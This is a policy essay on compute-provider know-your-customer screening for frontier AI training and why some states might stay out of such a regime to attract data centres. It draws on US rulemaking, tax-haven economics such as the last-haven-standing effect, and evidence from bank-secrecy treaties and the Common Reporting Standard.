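# Why states might stay out of compute customer-screening regimes to attract data-centre investment

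## What customer screening requires and what staying out means

Customer screening, or know-your-customer (KYC), means that a company must check who its customers are before it serves them. Banks have followed such rules for decades, mainly to guard against money laundering. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed similar rules for companies that rent out computing power, because training the most capable AI models takes so much of it that the supplier is well placed to notice. These proposals share a weakness, because customers can rent machines in other countries over the internet. A government that declines to adopt the rules might therefore draw data centres, or their customers, away from countries that do. The size of this effect depends on what the rules require and whom they cover.

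AI models run on specialised chips, and the largest models need many thousands of them in one place, with fast links between them. A data centre that can hold such a cluster costs a great deal before it earns anything, so many AI developers rent instead of building. Under the usual arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the compute provider owns and runs the hardware. The customer controls machines remotely and pays for the time, from a few seconds to several months. Compute providers range from operators of a single data centre to the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large data centres worldwide. The consultants Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of a global IaaS market of roughly $180 billion. Resellers buy capacity from providers and rent it to their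 own customers, whose identity the provider may never learn.

### How a screening rule works

Egan and Heim (2023) gave the idea its present form in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, building on a suggestion from Microsoft. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) then worked out how much of the screening a provider could do with data it already holds. In both papers, the checks apply only above a threshold of computation, somewhere near what the most capable models of the day require, so ordinary cloud customers are not screened.

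A provider can use its billing records to estimate how much computation a customer has used, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that peak that real workloads reach, and the time in use. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for a training run, which would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months. Orders of that size normally go through a sales team, so the provider knows of them in advance. For customers whose usage reaches the threshold gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of it, and ending the service at the threshold if the customer has not passed the checks.

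The provider first establishes the customer's legal identity by collecting its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It then identifies the company's beneficial owners, meaning the people who ultimately control it or own at least a quarter of it, and records each one's name, date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It checks all these details against public registers and against sanctions and export blacklists. The customer must also outline what the computing is for and say whether anyone else will sublet it.

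Once service starts, the provider watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose, such as signs that a customer is training a model after saying it would only run a finished one. It keeps records of whom it served and whom it turned away. It reports high-risk customers to the government, meaning those with strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models needed. Where the law forbids service, the provider refuses the customer or closes the account. Egan and Heim see this as the main advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can end a rental at any moment, while nobody can recall a chip after export.

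None of this requires the provider to read a customer's code or data, which also limits what it can find out. Heim and colleagues think that power draw and the traffic between machines can probably distinguish a large training run from other work. The provider cannot tell what data went into the model without access it does not have. Customers can also hide behind shell companies, or split one large job among several providers. Heim and colleagues expect splitting to be hard at the frontier because each new generation of models takes roughly ten times the computation of the last. With a threshold just above current models, an evader would need more than ten large providers, and few exist. That argument assumes that the large providers all screen. If one big provider were in an outside state (a state that hosts or wants data centres and has not joined the rules), the evader would not need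 to split the job.

### Rules in force and rules proposed

The United States has made the most developed attempt at a national rule, but it has stalled. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify their foreign customers. President Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, published on 29 January 2024, combined both requirements in one proposal.

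It was broader than the researchers' scheme. US providers would have had to verify every foreign customer, whatever the account size, and collect names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and internet addresses. Only the reports on AI training depended on scale. These would have covered the expected amount of computing, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. Providers would have had to hold their foreign resellers to the same checks and drop any reseller that did not report. A provider with an adequate anti-abuse programme could have applied for an exemption.

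The proposal also contained two "special measures" under which Commerce could order providers to restrict or close accounts. One covered the accounts of a particular foreign person. The other covered those of people in an entire foreign jurisdiction, if many people there used US cloud services for malicious hacking or resold them to those who did. This second measure is the closest the proposal comes to penalising a country for being a haven, but refusing to screen customers would not be enough to trigger it.

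Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of that year. No final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in a database of technology regulation, lists no step after comments closed and gives the status as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, from a similar database, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The 2021 order remained in force, and the White House (2025) continued the cyber emergency behind it in March 2025.

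Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would let Commerce require licences for remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and in March it was still in a Senate committee. A second bill, which two House members introduced in June, would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors evidently thought companies lacked clear permission to do so. Since November 2026, US export law has also required a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that rent significant capacity to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. This rule sets a condition on chips but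 does not create a general duty to screen customers.

No international screening regime for computing power, meaning rules that several states agree to apply, appears to be in force, but there are proposals for one. Egan and Heim propose copying the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. Its members write its standards against money laundering into their own law, and it publishes a list of jurisdictions that fall short, whose customers then face extra checks. Heim and colleagues add the option of a club that lets advanced chips go only to states that screen. Allison and Triolo suggest that AI developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. Since states have no regime to stay out of yet, claims about compute havens, meaning outside states that draw business because their oversight is weaker, are forecasts.

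### The haven worry as its authors put it

Egan and Heim wrote only a few sentences about the risk of the US acting alone. They thought the US share of the cloud market was large enough for a US-only rule to have an effect worldwide. Over time, though, such a rule could make US providers less attractive and push customers who highly value privacy to countries with laxer rules.

Heim and colleagues argue that if one country screens customers and others do not, both providers and customers have a reason to move elsewhere. They could do so fairly easily, because the large providers already have data centres in many countries and customers reach them remotely. The screening country would lose market share and the ability to monitor the work it was concerned about, while malicious users and high-risk projects would move to where scrutiny was weakest. Some governments might encourage this, especially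 those that doubt the risks of AI, much as Ireland used a low corporate tax rate to attract multinational companies.

The paper presents all this as a risk but does not estimate it. It lists "the elasticity of the global compute and AI markets" as an open research problem, meaning how much business moves when the burden in one place rises by a given amount. The more business moves, the more a lax state stands to gain, and if even a heavy burden moves little, the worry mostly goes away. Other parts of the paper suggest that little would move, because training a large model takes chips in one location, few providers can supply enough of them, and the United States and its allies control the manufacture of the best ones. Remote access makes it easy for a customer to send a job abroad, but only once there is a data centre there to receive it. The comparison with Ireland is also loose, since a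 tax rate affects every profitable company every year, while a frontier threshold would affect a handful of developers.

Industry made a simpler form of the argument in 2021, when Commerce first asked for views. Some respondents warned that the special measures would make US companies lose business, because foreign customers would move to providers with headquarters elsewhere. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, repeated the warning about the 2024 text. It argued that law-abiding foreigners might choose a non-US cloud to avoid the risk, while the criminals the rule was meant to stop would stay and cheat, using stolen identities, shell companies or accounts bought from people who had already passed the checks. Staff would have to examine identity papers in many languages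 by hand, which would slow every new account. Americans would have to prove their identity too, since otherwise a foreigner could escape the rule by claiming to be American.

These complaints are reasonable for a rule that covers someone renting a single server, but much weaker for one that starts at training runs costing tens of millions of dollars. ITIF does not estimate how many customers would leave, and those who left an American provider would not necessarily move their computing to another country. The 2024 proposal applied to US providers, so a state hoping to attract these customers would have needed non-US providers on its soil or an exemption for US companies' foreign subsidiaries, which commenters had asked Commerce to exclude.

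### Two ways a lax state could gain

A lax state could attract both law-abiding customers who want to avoid the burden of screening and criminals who want to evade it. The law-abiding firms would pass any check and merely dislike the cost, delay and paperwork. They would move only if screening were a greater burden than moving, which can mean more expensive electricity, slower connections, a longer wait for capacity or less reliable courts. The designers of a regime can reduce what a lax state gains from these firms by setting a high threshold and making checks quick, so that legitimate customers have little reason to leave.

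Barred customers are those who would fail screening or would pay extra to avoid it. They include respectable companies that do not want any government to know what they are training. Making screening cheap and quick does not reduce barred customers' demand for a haven. A blacklisted company cannot get service in a screening state at any price, so it will accept costs in a haven that would put off other customers, and stricter enforcement elsewhere sends the haven more such companies. How much of this business a haven can win depends on whether it can obtain chips, whether its providers answer to a foreign government, and how many barred customers can afford frontier capacity, meaning concentrations of chips large enough to train or run the most capable models.

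The harm also depends on who leaves. If many ordinary firms leave to save on paperwork, the screening states lose revenue and some oversight of work that was mostly harmless. A single barred developer with frontier capacity could defeat the purpose of the regime. Studies of data-centre costs and locations can therefore be reassuring about ordinary firms without addressing the more dangerous trade. Data on where companies under export restrictions now rent computing are better evidence about that trade.

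### Reasons for staying out that have nothing to do with investment

A government may also stay out because it cannot enforce customer screening. The US budget for 2024 allotted $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury unit that enforces customer screening at banks, including money for 350 staff. A compute regime would cover far fewer companies, but it would need officials who understand AI workloads, and Egan and Heim expect even the US government to know less than the firms it would regulate. They also recount that American regulators left the banking rules' reporting requirements unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and that banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A state could likewise join a compute regime and not enforce it, which would make that state as useful to barred customers as one that had never joined.

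Privacy law is a more formal obstacle, above all in Europe. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and ITIF regards European action against a US screening duty as inevitable. Heim and colleagues answer that the EU's data protection law protects individuals much more than companies, and that frontier customers are companies. This is right for usage records, but not for the birth dates and home addresses of beneficial owners, which are plainly personal data. The paper's other suggestion handles this problem better. The provider would report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would decide what to pass on.

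Other governments' concern is who controls the regime. Allison and Triolo point out that the US proposal served partly to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy, and that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu compete with American cloud providers in some markets, notably in the Global South. A non-aligned government that buys from both sides has reason to avoid a scheme that appears to serve one of them, whatever it thinks of AI risk. India, Britain and Japan have been exploring ways to expand their own computing capacity, which Heim and colleagues think could weaken interest in common rules.

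Some of America's allies, as well as its rivals, resent the reach of US law. The CLOUD Act of 2018, which helps US authorities obtain data that American companies store abroad, caused a backlash in France. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French experts warned President Macron that the cloud reporting plan could "reinforce American dominance" in AI. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the US chip rule of November 2026.

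Governments with these motives would respond to different offers. One that lacks staff might join if others paid for training, and one that objects to American jurisdiction might accept the same checks under its own law. Neither is staying out to attract data-centre investment, so counting the states that stay out would overstate how many are trying to become havens. Some could still become havens, because a barred customer needs only the absence of checks, whatever the reason for it.

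## Economic theory: when a state gains by staying out

Economists have long studied a similar choice in taxation. In the usual model, countries compete for capital that moves to wherever tax is lowest, and small countries gain most from undercutting. Suppose a country can attract 100 units of foreign capital by cutting its tax rate from 30% to 10%. The new capital brings in 10 units of revenue, but a large country with 1,000 units of capital at home loses 200 units of revenue from the cut, while a small one with 10 units at home loses only 2.

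A state that stays out of a screening regime gives up some protection against the misuse of AI, rather than tax revenue on the data centres it already has, so the arithmetic does not apply exactly. A small state again has less to lose, because most of the harm from a dangerous model would probably fall on other countries, while the host would keep the taxes, wages and electricity sales.

Slemrod and Wilson (2009), in *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens*, modelled havens that live off the revenue of other countries, which spend resources trying to stop the loss. In their model, the smaller countries choose to become havens. Closing some or all of the havens makes the other countries better off, but closing a small enough number of the larger ones also benefits the havens that remain, which is a concern for anyone trying to close havens one by one.

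### Why the last haven costs the most

Elsayyad and Konrad's *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (2010; journal version 2012) traced the problem to competition between havens. The model has one high-tax country and two havens. The high-tax country may first pay havens to close. It then sets its tax, any haven still open sets a fee for hiding capital, and investors decide where to put their money. Some investors always keep their money at home, some would use only one particular haven, perhaps because they speak its language, and the rest choose whichever haven is cheaper.

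In a simple example, 100 units of capital each face a tax of $1. Forty units never leave, 20 would go only to haven A, 10 only to haven B, and 30 to whichever haven is cheaper. A can always earn $20 by charging the full dollar to the 20 units that would go only there. It therefore never charges less than 40 cents, because it would then earn less than $20 even if it attracted all 50 units open to it. B can charge just under 40 cents, attract 40 units and earn almost $16. If B closes, A has no competitor and earns $50 by charging the full dollar on 50 units. If A closes instead, B earns $40.

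The cost of closing both havens depends on how the high-tax country makes its offers. If it pays both or neither, $36 is enough, because a haven that refuses will still have a competitor. If it buys them out one at a time, it pays $20 for A and then $40 for B, or $16 for B and then $50 for A. Elsayyad and Konrad prove that buying out the havens one at a time is never worth the money in their model, and that a country forced to do so should start with the strongest. The gap between the joint and one-at-a-time costs is widest when investors see the havens as identical. Competition then drives both havens' profits to zero, so a joint offer costs nothing, but the last haven left in a one-at-a-time buyout still demands a monopolist's profit.

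They also find that closing only one haven leaves the high-tax country worse off than closing neither, which contradicts Slemrod and Wilson. This is because the investors in their model are the high-tax country's own residents, so the higher fees at the remaining haven come out of national income. That result does not apply to computing, because screening states have no reason to mind if a blacklisted developer pays more for its chips. Some developers would be priced out, which is the purpose of the regime. But the remaining haven's profit would rise in computing too.

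Suppose that customers barred by the regime are worth 100 units of profit a year, and that five host states outside it share this equally, at 20 each. When one state joins, its barred customers move to the other four, which then earn 25 each. With three hosts left, each earns 33, with two, each earns 50, and the last can earn up to 100. An offer of 21 would have persuaded any of the five to join at the start, but the last host would reject it. Compensating each host in turn for what it earns just before joining costs about 228, while a single offer that takes effect only if all five accept costs 100.

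The fewer havens remain, the more each earns, so the last ones are the hardest to win over. Konrad and Stolper (2016) call this the "last-haven-standing effect" in *Coordination and the fight against tax havens* and point out that it gives havens a reason to hold out for the higher earnings. If all five hosts hold out, even the first may ask for far more than 20.

The last host might earn less than 100. Some barred customers might give up instead of moving, and the host might not have enough electricity or chips to serve the rest. New hosts could also open and take a share. Elsayyad and Konrad fix the number of havens at two, but in practice a sixth host may open after a government has paid five to stop. On the other hand, a lone host could raise its prices and earn more, which the example leaves out.

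A treaty could work like the joint offer if it took effect only once every important host had ratified it. No host could then gain by being the only one to refuse, because the others would not yet be bound. But any one of them could block the treaty, even for reasons unrelated to investment. Elsayyad and Konrad also found that each haven may refuse simply because it expects the other to. They suggest a very small payment to any haven that accepts alone, which is enough to prevent this.

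### What a host stands to lose

A data centre depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips, unlike a shell company, which needs only an entry in a register and perhaps a local lawyer. The United States and its allies could refuse to supply those chips to states that do not screen customers.

Let p be the chance that a host loses chip supply by staying out, and L the value of the supply it would lose. The host gains by staying out only if its profit from barred customers is greater than p times L. All the amounts must cover the same period and count only what the host country keeps. L is much more than the price of the chips, because it includes everything the host would have earned from them, from ordinary customers as well as barred ones.

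With L at 500, the last of the five hosts compares a profit of 100 with an expected loss of 500 times p. At p = 0.3 the expected loss is 150, so it joins. At p = 0.1 the expected loss is 50, so it stays out. The break-even point is p = 0.2, but it is much lower while there are other havens to share the business:

| Hosts still outside the regime | Yearly profit of each | Chance of losing chips above which joining pays (L = 500) |
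|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.20 |

A weak threat can therefore bring in some hosts but not all. At p = 0.1, three hosts join, the fourth is indifferent, and the last stays out. The threat still reduces the payment needed to persuade the last host, from more than 100 to just over 50.

The condition also shows which states a threat cannot deter. If a host has no ordinary data-centre business, it can lose only the barred customers' business, so L equals its profit of 100. Unless the cut-off is certain, p times L is then below 100 and staying out pays. But carrying out the threat would stop such a host from growing. Chip controls can limit a haven's capacity even when they do not change its government's decision, and tax authorities have no comparable way to limit a tax haven.

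The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a precedent for this kind of pressure. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that its trade bans kept industries from moving to non-member countries while still selling to members. *Earth stewardship* gives the threat of trade restrictions part of the credit for the treaty's success, and describes a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus to offer members of a climate agreement trade benefits that outsiders would not get. But the ozone treaty was a fairly easy case, because substitutes for the banned chemicals were available and most countries expected to gain from acting. Most hosts could not expect so clear a benefit from screening, so the chip threat would have to provide more of the incentive to join.

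### Whether customers would trust a haven

The calculation so far assumes that barred customers will come if a host lets them, an assumption that Konrad and Stolper's model drops. In the model, investors put their money in the haven, and the haven later decides whether to keep protecting them. By then it knows how much business it has attracted and how much harm foreign pressure is doing, though investors could only estimate that harm when they invested. If investors expect the haven to give in, they stay away, and without their business the haven has no reason to resist.

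A haven in this model gives in well before the cost of pressure reaches its potential profit. It holds out only while that cost is below a fraction of what it would earn if every investor came. The fraction is the investor's gain if the haven holds out, divided by the sum of that gain and the investor's loss if the haven gives in. In the model's notation, it is (t − s)/(τ − s), where t is the tax an investor would pay at home, s is the haven's fee and τ is the cost of being exposed.

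Suppose a barred developer would gain 20 if the host held out and lose 40 if the host gave in. The fraction is then one third, so the last host, with a possible profit of 100, would give in once its expected loss of chips passed 33. At p = 0.1 the expected loss is 50, so a host that would stay out on the simple calculation would join.

For computing, though, the customer's loss is probably smaller. A tax evader whose haven gives in can face prosecution for earlier years. A developer renting by the month would lose a deposit and perhaps an unfinished training run, but would not face prosecution at home if its own government approves of the work. With a loss of 5 instead of 40, the fraction rises to four fifths and the host stays out at p = 0.1. Developers that pay for a new data centre in the host country risk much more, so distrust would discourage them more than it would short-term renters.

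Konrad and Stolper also find that havens are better able to withstand pressure when taxes are high, and less able when evaders who are caught face heavy penalties. This suggests that states that screen compute customers should keep the checks light and penalise developers they catch using a haven, provided those developers have staff or assets within the states' reach.

### What weakens the threat

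Suppliers want to sell chips, so p is likely to be lower than governments announce. Elsayyad and Konrad, who model payments but not punishment, note that carrying out a threat harms the punisher too. A government that cuts off a host takes revenue from its own chip companies, and perhaps from its cloud companies if they have data centres there. No world government can force it to carry out the threat. The economist Scott Barrett makes this point about agreements between states in general in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). His example is the euro countries, which had agreed to punish members that broke their budget rules. The system broke down when members challenged it in late 2003, because the threat of punishment was not credible.

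The threat to cut off outside hosts may become more believable as hosts join the regime, because cutting off the last one means losing one market instead of five. To cancel out the last-haven problem in the example, p would have to rise fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.20. It might not rise that far, because the last host would be serving all the barred customers and would want more chips, making it a more valuable buyer.

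Uneven enforcement lowers p further. If suppliers keep selling to a friendly state that does not screen, other hosts will conclude that they can probably get an exemption too. For a host that joins the regime without enforcing it, p is the chance that inspectors catch it and suppliers then act. A host that expects lax inspection does better by joining this way than by staying out openly.

L depends mainly on what else the host can buy. If a rival supplier could replace 60% of the value of the lost chips, L would fall from 500 to 200. The last host would then stay out even at p = 0.3, because its expected loss would be only 60, and p would have to exceed 0.5 before joining became the better choice. Smuggled chips also reduce L, but by less. Suppliers weaken the threat by using it often, since each cut-off gives other hosts a reason to look for a second source.

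Timing also lowers L. Chips already in the country keep working after a cut-off, so much of the loss comes later, when the host cannot replace them with newer models. A government focused mainly on the next election might count only half of the total loss. L would then be 250 and the expected loss at p = 0.3 would be 75, so the last host would stay out.

Nobody has measured p or L for any real host, and the figures here only illustrate the reasoning. They show that fairly modest changes in either number are enough to change the last host's decision.

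### Whether a few large hosts are enough

The last-haven problem matters less if the regime can work without the last haven. In *Why cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) classifies global public goods, which are benefits no country can be excluded from, by which states' efforts determine whether they are supplied. Some depend on the combined efforts of all states. Cuts in greenhouse gases are the usual example, because a tonne less has the same effect wherever it comes from. Others, which Barrett calls weakest links, depend on the states that contribute least. Eradicating a disease is one example, since a single country where it survives can reinfect the rest. The Task Force thinks that smallpox may have been eradicated only because of a break in Sudan's long civil war. A few goods, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, need only one capable state or a small group.

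Suppose three large hosts have 90% of the world's advanced computing and agree to screen, while several small hosts with the other 10% stay out. If the harm from unscreened computing is proportional to its amount, the agreement removes nine tenths of the harm, and the states that stayed out hardly matter. This is roughly true of everyday abuse, such as renting servers for hacking or fraud, as long as the small hosts do not grow. If a single unscreened training run can do the damage, the same agreement may achieve almost nothing, because the developer needs only one host and will use one that stayed out.

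But a haven needs many chips to train a frontier model, whereas a country with very few infections can still restart an epidemic. Suppose a run needs 30,000 chips for three months. A haven with 3,000 would need two and a half years, by which time the model might no longer be near the frontier. Ten havens of that size could not share the run if the chips have to be in one place. A haven therefore adds little to this particular danger until it is large enough to host such a run, at which point it could defeat the regime on its own.

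Agreement among the large hosts is therefore enough as long as no outside state has a cluster above that size. The regime's share of world computing is a poor guide to whether it will work, because it could cover 99% and fail if the last 1% were a single large cluster, or cover 80% and succeed if the rest were in small ones.

Keeping the outsiders small could be difficult. As other havens join the regime, the last remaining haven's profits grow, giving it the money and the incentive to build a larger cluster. Chip suppliers could stop it if they act before the cluster is complete. The critical size will also change, as larger models raise it and more efficient training methods lower it for any given level of ability. A haven too small to matter today could therefore train a model of today's frontier quality a few years later.

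A clear danger line might help governments to agree. Barrett (2013) modelled climate treaties and found that they can easily coordinate countries when everyone knows exactly where catastrophe begins and avoiding it is worth far more than it costs. When avoiding it is worth less, treaties usually fail. Uncertainty about the line also makes cooperation harder. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which groups paid to stay clear of a danger line. It estimates that uncertainty may have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the line's value before groups cooperate. Even after a warning had narrowed the range, groups did not pay the full $132 that would have made them safe.

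In these climate models, the threshold applies to all countries' combined emissions, but for frontier training it applies to the largest cluster in any one outside state, so one government can cross it alone. Nobody knows where the threshold lies, because no one has measured how much computing makes a model dangerous. The figure of 10²⁶ operations in the 2023 US order determined who had to report. If current guesses are wrong by a factor of ten, the uncertainty is far greater than the groups in that experiment could have handled.

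## Statistical evidence from tax havens

Rich countries have made two large attempts since 2009 to end bank secrecy in tax havens, and central banks recorded where the deposits went. The first attempt mostly moved money from one haven to another. The second greatly reduced tax evasion, although the United States stayed out and appears to have gained deposits by doing so. Both attempts offer some evidence of what might happen to computing if only some states screened customers.

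### What the treaties of 2009 did

French banks report their customers' interest and dividends to the French tax office, so French savers can hardly hide this income there, whereas Swiss banks reported nothing until recently. In April 2009 the G20 told every haven to sign at least 12 treaties on sharing bank information and threatened sanctions against those that refused. Every haven agreed within five days, and the G20 declared bank secrecy over. By the end of the year havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

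*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) tested that claim using normally confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements. These showed how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, for every quarter from late 2003 to mid-2011. The paper compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not.

A treaty between a country and a haven reduced the deposits that the country's residents held there by about 11%. Tax evaders probably own only half of these deposits, so their holdings may have fallen by about 22%. But they did not bring the money home. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion between 2007 and 2011, while havens that signed many treaties lost deposits to those that signed few. Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the international standard, lost 15% of its deposits,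 while Cyprus, which signed two, gained 60%. Each additional treaty that a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that still had no treaty with it. The treaties did not affect deposits that banks hold with one another, which play no part in personal tax evasion, so the financial crisis is unlikely to explain the result.

For example, after France and Switzerland amended their treaty, someone secretly taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing $160 million in two undeclared Swiss accounts. The manager thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France. He suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to share information with France.

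The treaties had two weaknesses that a compute regime could easily repeat. Havens could reach the required number of treaties by signing with each other, and almost a third of those they signed in 2009 were with other havens. The treaties also provided information only on request, about a named person whom the authorities already suspected. The United States made 894 requests in five years under more than 80 treaties, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. A compute regime would have the same problem if providers disclosed a customer only when a foreign government asked about that customer by name. Johannesen and Zucman concluded that one agreement covering all havens at once would work better, as Elsayyad and Konrad had argued from theory.

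### Automatic exchange and the country that stayed out

The second attempt, the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD published in 2014, removed the need for governments to request data. Banks identify their foreign customers, including the people behind many private companies, and report their balances and income every year. The bank's government then passes the data to the customer's home country. Most large financial centres began doing this in 2017 or 2018. By March 2025, 126 jurisdictions had signed up, according to the charity Oxfam. The trade publication RegFollower reports that the latest annual exchange covered 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion.

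Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, looked for the same kind of movement as in 2009. They compared EU and OECD residents' deposits in six havens with those in non-haven countries from late 2014 to September 2017. Deposits in the havens fell by 11.5% relative to the others. Once the standard took effect, deposits in the United States, the only major financial centre that had not joined, rose by about 11% relative to other non-haven countries. In an earlier version of the paper, Casi and colleagues put the fall in havens at $46 billion and the rise in the United States at $60 billion.

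These two sums are close enough to suggest that the money crossed the Atlantic, but the data do not show where individual deposits went. The American estimate also depends on a single country, so the effect of the CRS is hard to separate from anything else that made the United States attractive in those years, such as the interest rate rises that the Federal Reserve began in December 2015. The direction of the effect is plausible, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

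The United States had little reason to join. Its own law already obliged foreign banks to report their American customers, so joining would mainly have meant giving information to other countries. The information it does give is limited. Godar and Vergara (2026) point out in *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* that American banks need not identify or report the people behind a company's account. Such a company is also easy to set up. Casi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers sent 2,336 inquiries to American firms that set up companies, and only 62 of the replies asked for photo identification.

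Over a longer period, the American gains look less like a result of staying out of the CRS. *Global Offshore Wealth, 2001–2023* (Faye, Godar and colleagues, 2025) estimates household wealth in foreign financial centres from a gap in international statistics. If a French saver holds American shares through a Swiss bank, the United States records a liability but neither France nor Switzerland records an asset. The American share of this wealth rose from 2% in 2001 to 10% in 2023. But Hong Kong's share rose from 4% to 20% and Britain's from 8% to 20%, and both apply the CRS. Switzerland's fell from almost half before the financial crisis to 22%. Faye and colleagues attribute much of the rise of Hong Kong and Singapore to Asian economic growth and to Chinese rules that channelled foreign investment through them.

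*State of Tax Justice 2025 Methodology Offshore Tax Evasion* (2025), by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, says the United States was the favourite place to hide wealth abroad by 2021 and estimates undeclared offshore wealth at $13.6 trillion. That is slightly more than the $13 trillion Faye and colleagues find for all offshore wealth, declared or not. Both estimates start from the same statistical gap, which appears whether or not owners declare their wealth to the tax office, so the campaign group's figure probably overstates evasion by a lot.

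The absence of the United States matters a great deal for some countries, though. Latin Americans hold 44% of their offshore wealth there. On paper, some form of automatic exchange covers 76% of what they hold abroad, but Godar and Vergara calculate that coverage falls to 44% if the information from the United States is worthless in practice. Similarly, one large state outside a compute-screening regime could do the most damage to the countries whose developers find its data centres easiest to use.

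### How far evasion fell

*Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues, 2023), published by the EU Tax Observatory (now the International Tax Observatory), gives the most optimistic global estimate. In 2007 and 2008, owners failed to declare 90–95% of offshore financial wealth. By 2022, the share had fallen to about 27% in the report's central scenario. The report concludes that automatic exchange reduced offshore evasion by a factor of about three in less than ten years, but it describes its estimates as tentative. Oxfam notes that the decline has slowed since 2018, leaving untaxed offshore wealth at 2–4% of world GDP.

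Better evidence has since come from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) uses about 650,000 reports a year from foreign banks, which the Danish tax agency matched with the income, wealth and bank transfers of the whole population. To see whether people brought money home, the paper compares transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in havens with payments from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The two moved together from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the other payments. Nearly all of the increase came from the richest 1%.

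Danes brought home about 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began declaring another 20%. Auditors could find a further 10% by using the new reports. Together these reduced the offshore tax gap, the tax lost on such wealth, by about 70%. Denmark has a capable tax agency and little offshore wealth for its size, so poorer countries may not do as well. Many of them receive no bank data, because only countries able to send such data can receive it. Godar and Vergara find that the exchange of bank data misses 37% of offshore wealth from sub-Saharan Africa and 48% from the Middle East and North Africa.

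These results differ from those of 2009 mainly because the reports are automatic and nearly all the large financial centres send them. With so few places left to go, many evaders complied instead of moving.

The offshore industry also survived. Household wealth held abroad is worth around a tenth of world GDP, as it was twenty years ago, although its owners now declare most of it. Many of them evidently had other reasons for using a foreign bank, such as better investment services or distrust of their own government. Hong Kong and Singapore gained business even after they stopped keeping accounts secret from foreign tax offices. This is some reassurance for a state that fears losing data centres if it joins a screening regime, provided most of its customers come for cheap power or available chips and would pass the checks.

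The remaining evasion tends to occur where the reporting rules don't apply. In close to 30% of the cases where Danes moved money to or from their own accounts abroad, the foreign bank had sent no report. Real estate falls outside the CRS, and Alstadsæter and colleagues cite research suggesting that owners may have moved about a quarter of their offshore financial wealth into property. Bomare and Collin, in *When Bankers Become Informants*, use leaked data from an Isle of Man bank to show that the rules exempted it from reviewing and reporting 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there, and passed the duty to smaller entities. Boas, Collin and colleagues, in *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, estimate that coverage ranges from 38% to 93% of offshore wealth across the countries for which they have the most detailed data.

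Resellers are the obvious counterpart in computing to those smaller entities. If a rule covers large providers but lets them rely on resellers' checks, much of the capacity could go unexamined even in a state that has joined the regime.

### Why the havens joined

Tax havens gave up secrecy under pressure, not because the argument for taxing the rich persuaded them. Much of the pressure came from the United States through the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010, which requires banks around the world to report their American customers to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30%. A bank that refused and was due $100 million in interest from American bonds would lose $30 million, even if it had only a handful of American customers. The US government negotiated with other countries from 2012 to 2014,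 and the first data arrived in 2015. Almost all financial institutions agreed to report, according to Boas and colleagues.

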